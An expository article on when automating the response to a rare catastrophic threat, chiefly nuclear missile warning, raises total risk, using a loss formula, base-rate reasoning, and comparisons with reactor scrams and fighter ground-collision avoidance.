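# When Automating the Response to a Rare Catastrophic Threat Raises Total Risk

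## Early warning, response and degrees of automation

An automatic response is an action that a machine takes when set conditions are met, without a person approving it. For example, a reactor may shut itself down when it overheats. Automation saves time, which matters most when a threat leaves only minutes to respond, but it also removes the person who might have recognized a false alarm. When the threat is a nuclear attack, responding to a false alarm could itself start a nuclear war. The total risk of such a system is therefore the expected yearly loss from the threat plus the expected yearly loss from mistaken responses.

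At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. One of three radars on the US West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In a memo to Brzezinski that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called the experience chilling and recalled wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater later investigated the warning system for the Senate, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart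 and Goldwater 1980), traced the warning to a rocket body that was about to fall from low orbit.

If a machine had been in the duty officer's place, the outcome would have depended on its rule. A machine set to respond to any high-confidence report from a single radar would have responded. One set to wait for a second sensor would have done nothing, which was right that morning, but waiting might have made the response too late if the missile had been real.

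### How missile warning works

Missile warning is part of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect nuclear attacks and order launches. In the United States, infrared satellites would give the first sign of an attack by detecting the heat of a rocket motor within minutes of liftoff. Software compares that heat signature with those from earlier launches. Ground radars then track the missile in mid-flight. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists radar sites in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom.

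The two-sensor rule, officially called "dual phenomenology", requires both kinds of sensor to agree before anyone believes a warning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the term as drawing on two independent sources that work on different physical principles. The difference in physics makes the rule useful. Sunlight on high cloud can resemble a rocket plume in an infrared satellite's data, as it did for a Soviet satellite in 1983, according to UPI (2019), but it gives a radar nothing to track. A falling rocket body shows up on radar, but no launch flare comes before it.

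The rule protects only against errors in the sensors. When false data enters the system after the sensors, as a test scenario did in November 1979, the screens can show an attack that no satellite or radar has detected, and somebody has to compare the screens with the raw data. The American system made that comparison possible for submarine-launched missiles, which leave the least time to respond. Hart and Goldwater describe satellites and coastal radars sending their data directly to four command posts at once. Three of those posts also received a separate analysis from NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America.

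### False alarms, missed threats and the base rate

A false alarm (false positive) is a warning of a threat that is not there. A missed threat (false negative) is a real threat that the system reports too late or not at all. Designers can reduce one type of error by changing the system's sensitivity, but this increases the other. Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem because the satellites had to detect every launch without flooding the command posts with irrelevant detections.

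Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a 2011 rulebook from US Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. The rulebook treats the rate of false reports as something operators can adjust but never bring to zero, and it balances speed against certainty differently for different users. Warning of a nuclear attack on the United States has to be unambiguous, but warning of short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad has to be quick, so commanders accept more false reports. If those troops receive a false report, operators must promptly send a cancellation, whereas failing to report a real missile counts as a "mission failure". Tolerating false reports to avoid missing a real missile makes sense when the usual response is to take shelter, but it would make much less sense if the response were a nuclear launch.

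How much to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how often the threat occurs. When the threat is very rare, most alarms will be false even if the sensor is very good. No state has ever launched nuclear missiles at the United States, so every American alarm of such an attack has been false.

### From sensor to president

In the Cold War system, a warning from the sensors had to pass through a series of increasingly high-level telephone conferences before it reached the president, and people at each level could stop it from going further.

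The lowest was the Missile Display Conference, which linked duty officers at the four command posts. The sensors sent launch data automatically, and NORAD's command director then spoke to the sensor sites to find out what they had seen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* described this procedure in the 1980s. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, set off by harmless physical events or by changes to the sensors. Another 78 in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. The conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether a threat was present.

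If the commander thought an attack was possible, a Threat Assessment Conference followed. It brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order early steps to help forces survive, such as readying an airborne command post for take-off. The senators found that four were held in 1979 and 1980. The highest level was the Missile Attack Conference, which included the president. None had taken place when the senators wrote, and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, who modelled the process mathematically in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), knew of none in the United States since.

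In that model, a Threat Assessment Conference meets only after a second sensor system corroborates the first. Practice was looser, as the conference that woke Odom met on the report of one radar. His memo also mentions a "NUCFLASH" call that the duty officer should technically have started. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) lists that call as a type separate from the threat and attack conferences.

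The evidence needed to escalate an alert could also shrink in a crisis. In an appendix to their paper, Barrett and colleagues draw on Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Any two of them justified a high-confidence assessment. If intelligence already pointed towards war, a false alarm from one sensor could be enough. NORAD would even have counted the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. The two-sensor rule was therefore weakest in a crisis, when leaders would be most ready to believe a warning.

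Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the history of this arrangement back to Truman. According to a Congressional Research Service primer on launch authority, military leaders first brief the president on the attack and the options. The president then picks a prepared war plan, or asks for another if time allows, and uses a personal code to prove that the order is genuine. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order.

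American planners hold the whole system to what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. Weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without that order. A president who orders a launch because of a false alarm does not violate this requirement. Barrett and colleagues call this inadvertent war, to distinguish it from accidental and unauthorised launches, and locks and codes do not prevent it.

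### Flight time, decision time and the choice to wait

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that or less. Decision time, which runs from a credible warning to the last moment when a response is still possible, is shorter than the flight. Detecting and confirming the launch takes up the start of the flight, and sending and carrying out orders takes up the end. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think a president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and choose.

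These limits matter to a state that plans to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. The alternative is to ride out the attack and decide how to respond after it has landed. A state can wait if enough of its forces will survive, as submarines at sea and bombers already in the air might. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) explains that launching on warning is appealing because even the most vulnerable missiles can then take part in a retaliation. China, like the United States and Russia, has its own version of the idea, called "early warning counterstrike". The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2025 Pentagon assessment that Chinese radars and infrared satellites support it.

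Sources use different terms for launching before impact. Podvig uses "launch on warning" for any launch between warning and impact, while the Congressional Research Service calls much the same option "launch under attack". Barrett and colleagues distinguish the two by the evidence required: launch on warning needs a report from one family of sensors, either satellites or radars, and launch under attack needs reports from both. Podvig's broad definition is enough for comparing a launch before impact with waiting for impact, but the narrower one is needed to show how much decision time is lost by waiting for a second type of sensor. The table gives Barrett and colleagues' best guesses for decision time in minutes, with the full range in brackets. They took the figures from earlier unclassified estimates.

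| Country receiving the warning, and type of missile | Launch under attack (both sensor families) | Launch on warning (one sensor family) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, land-based missile | 15.25 (8 to 22.5) | 20.25 (15 to 25.5) |
| United States, submarine missile | 0 (0 to 2.5) | 3.25 (0 to 5.5) |
| Russia, land-based missile | 11 (2 to 20) | 16 (9 to 23) |
| Russia, submarine missile | 0 (0 to 1) | 0 (0 to 1) |

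Waiting for the second family of sensors takes about five of the sixteen or twenty minutes available against a land-based missile, and all of the time available against a submarine missile aimed at the United States. Cortino and Murphy expect hypersonic glide missiles, which are fast and hard to track, to cut decision time further.

### Four steps a machine can take over

A response system can be automated to different degrees, because the path from sensor to launch has four steps and a machine can take over each one separately.

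Detecting means picking a launch out of the background. Machines have done this for decades, since nobody watches the Earth's infrared glow by eye.

Assessing means deciding whether the detection is a real missile and whom it threatens. During the Cold War, computers calculated tracks and impact points, and officers judged whether to believe the results.

Recommending means proposing a response. Staff prepare war plans in advance, and software could match a plan to an attack as it unfolds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* treats warning, decision support and targeting as separate subsystems and covers how AI might fit into each.

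Acting means carrying out the response. A commander can reverse some actions, such as starting a bomber's engines, but cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch.

A state can automate detection, assessment and recommendation but leave the decision to act to a person. Such a system has a human check, usually called a human "in the loop", who must judge an alarm before the response can go ahead. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* contrasts this with a human "on the loop", who can stop a machine's action but whose approval the machine does not need. By the definition given at the start, a system with a person on the loop responds automatically, even though that person can veto the response.

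Promises to keep people in the loop do not all cover the same steps. In 2022 the United States pledged a human role in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, which includes the earlier steps of assessing and recommending. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could honour it while automating every step before that decision.

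The value of requiring human approval depends on how much time people have to judge the alarm. Hart and Goldwater were reassured that trained people judged the data at every step and that only they could order action. After the alarm of November 1979, Defence Secretary Harold Brown likewise praised a design that let human judgement override computer mistakes, in a memo to Carter included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. But those people had time to examine the data. Brown reported that the official verdict on the November alarm came within six minutes. Barrett and colleagues assume that operators need about three and a half minutes on average to resolve a Missile Display Conference, which fits comfortably into the decision time for a land-based missile. For a submarine missile, the best guess for the decision time is 3.25 minutes with one family of sensors and none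 at all with two, so even an alarm of ordinary difficulty would take longer to resolve than the time available.

A president in that position can accept or reject the machine's assessment but cannot test it. Odom saw this problem in 1979. He told Brzezinski that the switchboard could have put Carter on the line at once, but that Carter would have had only uncertain data and no basis for a confident decision. Approval of that kind is nominal, because the person holds the authority but the machine supplies everything the decision rests on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, makes the president more likely to accept the assessment. Podvig adds that short deadlines force organisations to design procedures that favour a quick response, and that a false warning then goes through the same steps as a real one.

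The number of human steps can also fall when tension rises. The rulebook that Hayes studied requires operators of the short-range warning system to take two separate actions before they release a missile report, to prevent accidental reports. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one action.

Even a nominal check affects what happens if time runs out. If a president hesitates for three minutes, a system with a person in the loop does not launch, and the country rides out any attack, whereas a system with a person on the loop launches.

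## The condition for automation to raise total risk

A system that launches when the president hesitates may make a country safer or less safe than one that holds back, depending on how often attacks and false alarms occur, how the system reacts to each, and how much harm follows. A formula for total risk combines these quantities and gives the exact condition under which automation does more harm than good.

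### Total risk as a formula

Suppose a country suffers *a* attacks per year on average. For a rare threat this is a small fraction: one attack in a thousand years makes *a* equal to 0.001. The formula needs six more quantities:

- *L* is the loss from an attack that goes unanswered, counted for example in deaths.
- *B* is the part of that loss that a response averts.
- *p* is the chance that the system responds to a real attack.
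- *f* is the number of false alarms per year.
- *q* is the chance that the system responds to a false alarm.
- *H* is the loss from a mistaken response.

An attack costs *L*, minus the *B* that a response averts in a fraction *p* of cases. A false alarm costs *H* in a fraction *q* of cases. Total risk, *R*, is therefore:

*R* = *a*(*L* − *pB*) + *fqH*

All the estimates have to cover the same people. A government that counts only its own citizens will get a smaller *H* than one that counts everyone, but its *H* will still be large, because a country attacked with nuclear weapons by mistake is likely to fire back.

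The closest published counterpart is an equation in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (2018) by Seth Baum, who also co-developed the inadvertent-war model in the previous section. The equation adds two yearly rates of nuclear war. The first is the rate of events that could provoke a deliberate first strike, multiplied by the chance that such an event leads to one. The second is the rate at which a state wrongly believes it is under attack, multiplied by the chance that it then launches. The equation counts wars, so a war begun by mistake has the same weight as one begun on purpose. Counting losses instead allows the two to differ and brings in *B*, the good that a response does.

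Automation changes *p* and *q*. A machine is quick and does not hesitate, so it answers more real attacks, but it also answers more false alarms. If *a* stays the same, automation raises total risk when:

*f* × (rise in *q*) × *H* > *a* × (rise in *p*) × *B*

The left side is the extra yearly loss from mistaken responses, and the right side is the extra yearly loss that the faster response averts. *L* no longer appears on either side, so the size of an attack alone, however terrible, gives no reason to automate the response, and any reason has to come from *B*.

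Paté‐Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, weighed the same two errors for American nuclear forces. They compared four policies, ranging from launch on warning to launch only after impact, and calculated the chances of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond under each. With their inputs, launches caused by false alarms were the main danger. But as Baum points out, they called those inputs "deliberately arbitrary", so their result illustrates a method but isn't evidence about real forces.

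### A worked example

These figures are illustrative. On average, a real attack comes once in 1,000 years (*a* = 0.001), and a false alarm serious enough to set off the machine comes once in two years (*f* = 0.5). With a human check, the country responds to 80% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms. It misses the other 20% of real attacks because people run out of time or disbelieve a true warning. The machine responds to 99% of real attacks and every false alarm. A mistaken response does as much harm as a correct response prevents (*H* = *B*).

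Automation then adds 0.5 × 0.99 × *H* = 0.495*H* to the expected yearly loss and saves 0.001 × 0.19 × *B* = 0.00019*B*. The added loss is about 2,600 times the saving. The table shows the totals in units of *H* if *L* also equals *B*.

| | With a human check | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of responding to a real attack (*p*) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Chance of responding to a false alarm (*q*) | 0.01 | 1 |
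| Expected yearly loss from attacks | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |
| Expected yearly loss from mistaken responses | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Total risk | 0.0052 | 0.50001 |

In this example, the machine nearly eliminates the loss from attacks, but that loss was already a small part of the total. Mistaken responses account for most of the risk even when people check every alarm.

Most of the factor of 2,600 comes from false alarms being 500 times as common as real attacks. The remaining factor of about five arises because automation raises the probability of a response by 99 percentage points for false alarms but by only 19 for real attacks.

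With everything else unchanged, automation would break even only if false alarms came less than once in about 5,200 years. Alternatively, the machine could become better at dismissing them. At one false alarm every two years, it would have to respond to no more than 1.04% of them, compared with 1% for the people it replaces. Its speed would therefore make up for only a slightly worse ability to recognise false alarms.

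### How likely an alarm is to be real

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same problem from the point of view of somebody looking at a screen. The chance that an alarm is real equals the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

chance that an alarm is real = (*a* × detection rate) / (*a* × detection rate + *f*)

With a detection rate of 99%, the example produces 0.00099 real alarms a year and 0.5 false ones, so about one alarm in 500 is real.

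Most people would guess a much higher figure for a sensor that catches 99% of attacks, because they consider the sensor's accuracy and forget how rare the threat is. This is the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) introduces it with a medical test. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and the test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

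Even a system with a low false-alarm rate can have this problem. If the warning system in the example raised one false alarm per century instead of one every two years, most operators would never see one in their careers, yet an alarm would still be real only about 9% of the time. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) proves a general version of this result for systems that screen large populations. When the expected number of real targets is less than one, alarms lose their value as evidence before false alarms become frequent. A good record over several decades is therefore weak evidence that the next nuclear alarm will be real.

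Evidence from outside the sensor can considerably change the odds that an attack is real. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an intelligence analyst who updates the chance of an attack with each new signal, and applies the model to the weeks before Pearl Harbor. The Japanese fleet's radio silence carried a good deal of information, which analysts at the time misread. Missing signals can also be reassuring, as in October 1979, when the absence of a second radar track was a reason to doubt the reported missile off Oregon. A machine can use such evidence only if its designers anticipated it.

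### When a response is worth making

Let *r* be the chance that a particular alarm is real, after taking all the evidence into account. Responding averts *B* with probability *r* and causes *H* with probability 1 − *r*. It reduces expected loss when *rB* is greater than (1 − *r*)*H*, which rearranges to:

*r* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Doctors have used this rule for decades. Pauker and Kassirer derived it for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the equivalent form 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without, and *H* is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment. The threshold can lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) gives the example of malaria, which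 can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. The same doctor would want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

When *H* equals *B*, the threshold is 50%, far above the 0.2% chance that the alarm is real. Responding to such an alarm would be warranted only if a correct response averted about 500 times as much loss as a mistaken one causes. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, as Baum recounts, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck imagine a president whose two advisers put the chance that an attack is under way at 20% and 30%. A president who trusts them equally arrives at 25%. That is still below the threshold for equal *H* and *B*, and launching would reduce expected loss only if *B* were more than three times *H*. Baum doubts that real presidents reason in this way, but the rule can still be used to judge a decision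 however the president reached it.

Automating the response can lower total risk when a mistaken response does little harm. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) models a company network that cuts off suspicious activity automatically. It assumes a 2% chance of an active breach on any given day, and false alerts on 1% to 5% of days without a breach. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alert rate of 3%, an alert raises the chance of a breach from 2% to 38%. If an unnecessary shutdown does a tenth as much harm as a timely one prevents, shutting down is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 9%, so the system should act on the alert without waiting for anyone.

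Warning a leader also does much less harm than launching a missile. Blum and Paté-Cornell find that even a fairly improbable attack can justify a warning if its consequences would be severe enough.

When a machine replaces a human check, the threshold has to apply to the alarms on which the machine would respond and people would not. In the worked example, these include 0.00019 real attacks and 0.495 false alarms a year, so only about one in 2,600 is real. That is lower than the one in 500 for all alarms because people would already respond to most of the real attacks. Automation is worthwhile only if responding to these remaining alarms makes sense.

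### The trade-off between false alarms and missed threats

Requiring a stronger signal before the system raises an alarm lowers both *f* and *p*. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. At one end of the curve, the system treats every event as an attack, so it detects every attack but raises every possible false alarm. At the other end, it treats no event as an attack, so it raises no false alarms but detects nothing.

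The best setting is the one at which slightly lowering the signal threshold would add as much expected loss from mistaken responses as it would prevent from real attacks. This applies the condition for automation to a small change in sensitivity. If attacks are very rare, or mistaken responses very harmful, the best setting is strict, and the system will miss some attacks it could have detected.

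Axelsson showed how low the false alarm rate might have to be for intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins to computer systems. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 2% are real.

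The detection rate matters much less. At the stricter false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real even if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that how well a detector suppresses false alarms, rather than how well it recognises intrusions, limits its usefulness. Several of the detectors for which he found published results had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. His figures for the network were assumptions, as he acknowledged, but the argument depends only on harmless records vastly outnumbering harmful ones.

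Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the problem persisted. Most machine-learning detectors raised a false alarm on about one in 100 harmless events, though in rare cases the rate was one in 1,000. In a 1999 version of his paper, Axelsson recalled an early hope that detectors would become reliable enough to respond to intrusions unsupervised, and added that much research remained to be done.

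A high false-alarm rate can be reasonable when people review the alarms before any response. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its designers had expected. They attributed the excess to the base-rate fallacy, but preferred to keep the detector sensitive and have human analysts review its alerts, because a stricter one might have missed real attacks. Their choice works because checking a harmless command takes an analyst little time.

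Removing the analysts without changing the detector would turn each of those false positives into a mistaken response. Similarly, a missile-warning sensor whose designers expected officers to question its reports is probably too sensitive to trigger a launch by itself. A fair comparison would therefore be between the human-checked system and an automatic one with a stricter trigger. The stricter trigger would lower *f* but also give up some of the gain in *p* that made automation attractive.

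Waiting for more evidence is another way to reduce false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times, since acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes a detector useless. A state under missile attack is less able to wait, because a late warning counts as a missed threat.

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree can reduce *f* much further than tightening the requirement for one. Baum cites a 1985 thesis by Marsh, who calculated that satellites and radars would both falsely report a land-based missile attack within the missiles' flight time only about once in 20,000 years. That would meet the example's limit of once in 5,200 years. But Marsh's figure holds only if the satellites and radars fail independently. It also leaves out false data that enters the system after the sensors, as happened in November 1979.

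### What retaliation averts and what deterrence can save

The example set *B* equal to *H*, which favors automation when the response is a nuclear launch. Unlike a shelter or an interceptor, retaliation cannot reduce the loss from missiles already in the air. It can reduce the total loss only by destroying weapons that the enemy has not yet fired or by persuading the enemy to stop.

William Odom, whom the Pentagon woke in October 1979, doubted that a quick launch would achieve even this. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), he argued that American missiles launched under attack would hit "empty Soviet silos", and that their explosions might destroy other American warheads arriving in a follow-up strike. He wanted the option removed from the war plan. An attacker that kept many missiles in reserve would leave better targets, so *B* need not be zero, but it could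 easily be far smaller than *H*. If *B* is a hundredth of *H*, the response threshold rises from 50% to 99%, and the added loss in the example becomes about 260,000 times the saving. If *B* is zero, responding would not reduce losses even if an attack were certain.

Retaliation is therefore valuable mostly as a deterrent, which makes an attack less likely and so lowers *a* in the formula. Supporters of automation argue that a response that no surprise attack can prevent would deter better. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system to keep its deterrent credible.

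Baum treats the alert level of nuclear forces as a choice of this kind. Keeping missiles ready for a quick launch may discourage deliberate attacks and the crises that lead to them. It may also make it easier to launch on false information and reduce the evidence a state needs to believe it is under attack. The best alert level minimises the total risk of deliberate and mistaken attacks.

His equation also implies an upper limit on what deterrence can save. The rate of deliberate attacks cannot fall below zero, so the most that better deterrence can achieve is to remove the attack risk that already exists. In terms of losses, that limit is *a*(*L* − *pB*), with *a* and *p* at the values they would have under a human check. Automation raises total risk, however well it deters, when:

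*f* × (rise in *q*) × *H* > *a*(*L* − *pB*)

Suppose that retaliation averts nothing once an attack has begun, and that an attack and a mistaken response are equally harmful (*L* = *H*). The limit in the worked example is then 0.001 of *H* per year, while automation adds a loss of 0.495 of *H* per year. Even if automation prevented every nuclear attack, it would offset only about one five-hundredth of the loss it adds. Perfect deterrence would make up for the false alarms only if they came less than once in about 990 years.

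A supporter of automation could reply that nuclear forces also deter invasion and blackmail, so *a* and *L* should include those threats. Including them would raise the limit, but the limit would still cover only the risk that remains under the country's existing deterrent, because the threat of retaliation ordered by a president also deters attacks.

### Uncertainty about the rate of attack

Nobody knows *a*, because states have used nuclear weapons in only one war and forecasters have almost nothing against which to check their estimates. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a March 2022 exercise in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%.

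Larger surveys narrow the range somewhat. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. Earlier surveys, which asked about events ranging from a single nuclear attack to the loss of a tenth of humanity, imply between 0.05% and 2.2% a year. Most of these figures overstate *a* for any one country, because they cover wars anywhere in the world and include wars that begin by mistake.

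Despite this uncertainty, a decision based on expected loss needs only an average of the plausible values of *a*, because total risk rises in proportion to *a*. If *a* were 2.2% a year, the highest of the survey figures, automation in the worked example would still add about 120 times as much loss as it saved. Automation would reduce total risk only if *a* exceeded 2.6 attacks per year. The uncertainty is decisive only for a system whose false alarms are extremely rare, or whose machine dismisses them nearly as well as people do. In those cases, the answer depends on small differences between numbers that nobody can measure.

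The rate may also rise. The median participant in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. Tripling *a* in the example would reduce the factor of 2,600 to about 870.

An acute crisis could raise *a* much more for a few days or weeks, and a government might consider switching on an automatic system only then. At the example's false-alarm rate, this would start to lower total risk when the chance of an attack reached about 20% per month. But false alarms are also likely to multiply in a crisis, as forces move and each side views the other's actions with suspicion. If *f* rose tenfold, the chance of an attack would have to reach nearly 90% per month. If *a* and *f* rose by the same factor, the comparison would not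 change, although both of the losses being compared would grow.

People believe alarms more readily in a crisis, so *q* also rises for the human check, which narrows the gap between people and machine. Automation then adds less risk, but only because the human check has lost some of its value. The machine is no safer, and total risk is higher than in peacetime with either system.

### Whether expected loss is the right measure

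Expected loss is an average, which may be a poor guide for the largest wars. Since Lewis Fry Richardson, researchers have found that deaths in war roughly follow a power law. In the data, a war ten times as deadly is less than ten times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size contributes more to the average than the step before. If this pattern held for wars of every size, without limit, the average would be infinite.

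In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe replaced the power law with a distribution that has a finite average and applied it to attacks on NATO countries. Wars that kill between 100 million and a billion people still contributed the most expected deaths, 35,000 a year, compared with about 12,000 from wars that kill between one and ten million. Their data on past wars contained no losses in the 100 million to a billion range, so this part of the estimate rested entirely on extrapolation.

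They concluded that acting on a warning is rational only if the detection system can establish an upper limit on the deaths to come, for example by confirming that just ten missiles are coming. If the retaliation could be of any size, no achievable false-alarm rate would be low enough. Their model assumes perfect detection and uses mostly conventional wars as a guide to nuclear ones, so its figures deserve little weight. But the difficulty they found arises whenever the worst outcomes dominate *H*, because the answer then depends on guesses about wars that have never happened.

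Extinction is harder to weigh because it would also prevent all future generations, and there is no agreed way to compare that loss with deaths. A government could avoid the question by minimising the chance of extinction instead. *H* would then be the chance that a mistaken response leads to extinction, and *B* would be the amount by which a response to a real attack lowers the chance of extinction. The condition for automation would have the same form, but *B* is likely to be very small or even negative, because retaliation would burn more cities and their smoke would block more sunlight. Baum cites a 2010 review by Robock which found that a full-scale war between Russia and the United States would threaten most of the world's people with starvation. Robock thought extinction unlikely, though Baum notes that Robock's wording does not rule it out.

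Some governments might object to expected loss for the opposite reason, because they regard defeat without any reply as worse than its death toll alone would make it and would accept extra risk to avoid it. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for such preferences in medicine by weighting a treatment's harm by how much the patient minds it. A government could likewise give more weight to an unanswered attack than to a mistaken war. In the worked example, automation would become the better choice only if the government gave the unanswered attack about 2,600 times as much weight.

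## Automatic protection in reactors, aircraft and air defence

For nuclear retaliation, most terms in the total-risk formula are guesses, but other automatic systems have been in service long enough for engineers to measure some of these terms. The emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors and a US Air Force system that stops fighter jets from hitting the ground both have a good record. However, flight software on Boeing's 737 MAX and Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 killed people they were meant to protect.

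### Reactor shutdown

A scram, or reactor trip, is the sudden shutdown of a nuclear reactor, usually by rapid insertion of control rods into the core. Either an operator or an automatic protection system can start one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tracked scrams at American commercial reactors since 2011 (*Operating Reactor Scram Trending*). *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally by the trade website NukeWorker, puts the total at 779, of which 464 were automatic, or about 30 a year.

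A typical automatic reactor trip attracts little notice. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 21, 2025* (2025) describes a reactor at 74% power that tripped on a "negative rate" signal, which indicates that power is falling unusually fast. All the control rods went in, relief valves removed the remaining heat, and the neighbouring unit was unaffected.

Nobody knows how many of the 464 automatic trips prevented serious damage, and it may be very few. This is acceptable because a needless trip does little harm. Over the past five years, reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to full power, according to NukeWorker. If an accident would lose the owner 20 years of the reactor's output and hurt nobody, then by the threshold in the previous section, shutting down is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real emergency is above about one in 660. Counting harm to the public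 would lower the threshold much further. The 11 days probably also overstate the loss from a false alarm, since some of that time must be spent repairing faults that needed repair anyway.

A shutdown carries some risk because the core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and the plant has to remove it. The NRC therefore keeps a separate count of scrams with complications. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, calls these infrequent. Riti wrote for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body that wants the NRC to drop the separate count. The paper also reports that the NRC counts all unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation and inspects each one afterwards. An earlier version of the complications measure raised concerns about its effect on operators' decisions. An operator who knows that a shutdown will count against the plant might hesitate to order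 one, but an automatic trip does not need an operator's order.

### Ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or blacked out from a hard turn. A member of an Air Force test squadron told DefenceTalk that the service had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people. Warnings help some pilots, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to one. Requiring a human check in those cases would leave almost no chance of a timely response.

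The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can take over the controls from the pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system saved a student who blacked out in an F-16 during a training mission. It levelled the aircraft, and the student regained consciousness and pulled up harder.

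Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory, another of the developers, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of these crashes. The US Navy is preparing to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, and Israel is about to fit it to F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

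Preventing collisions is only the third priority in the design. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions for other aircraft, gives the order:

1. Do no harm. If the system cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because a pull-up based on wrong data could fly the aircraft into the ground.
2. Do not interfere. The system stays inactive unless a collision is imminent. Pilots who kept having the controls taken from them would turn it off, and the sudden manoeuvres could disorient them.
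3. Avoid ground collisions.

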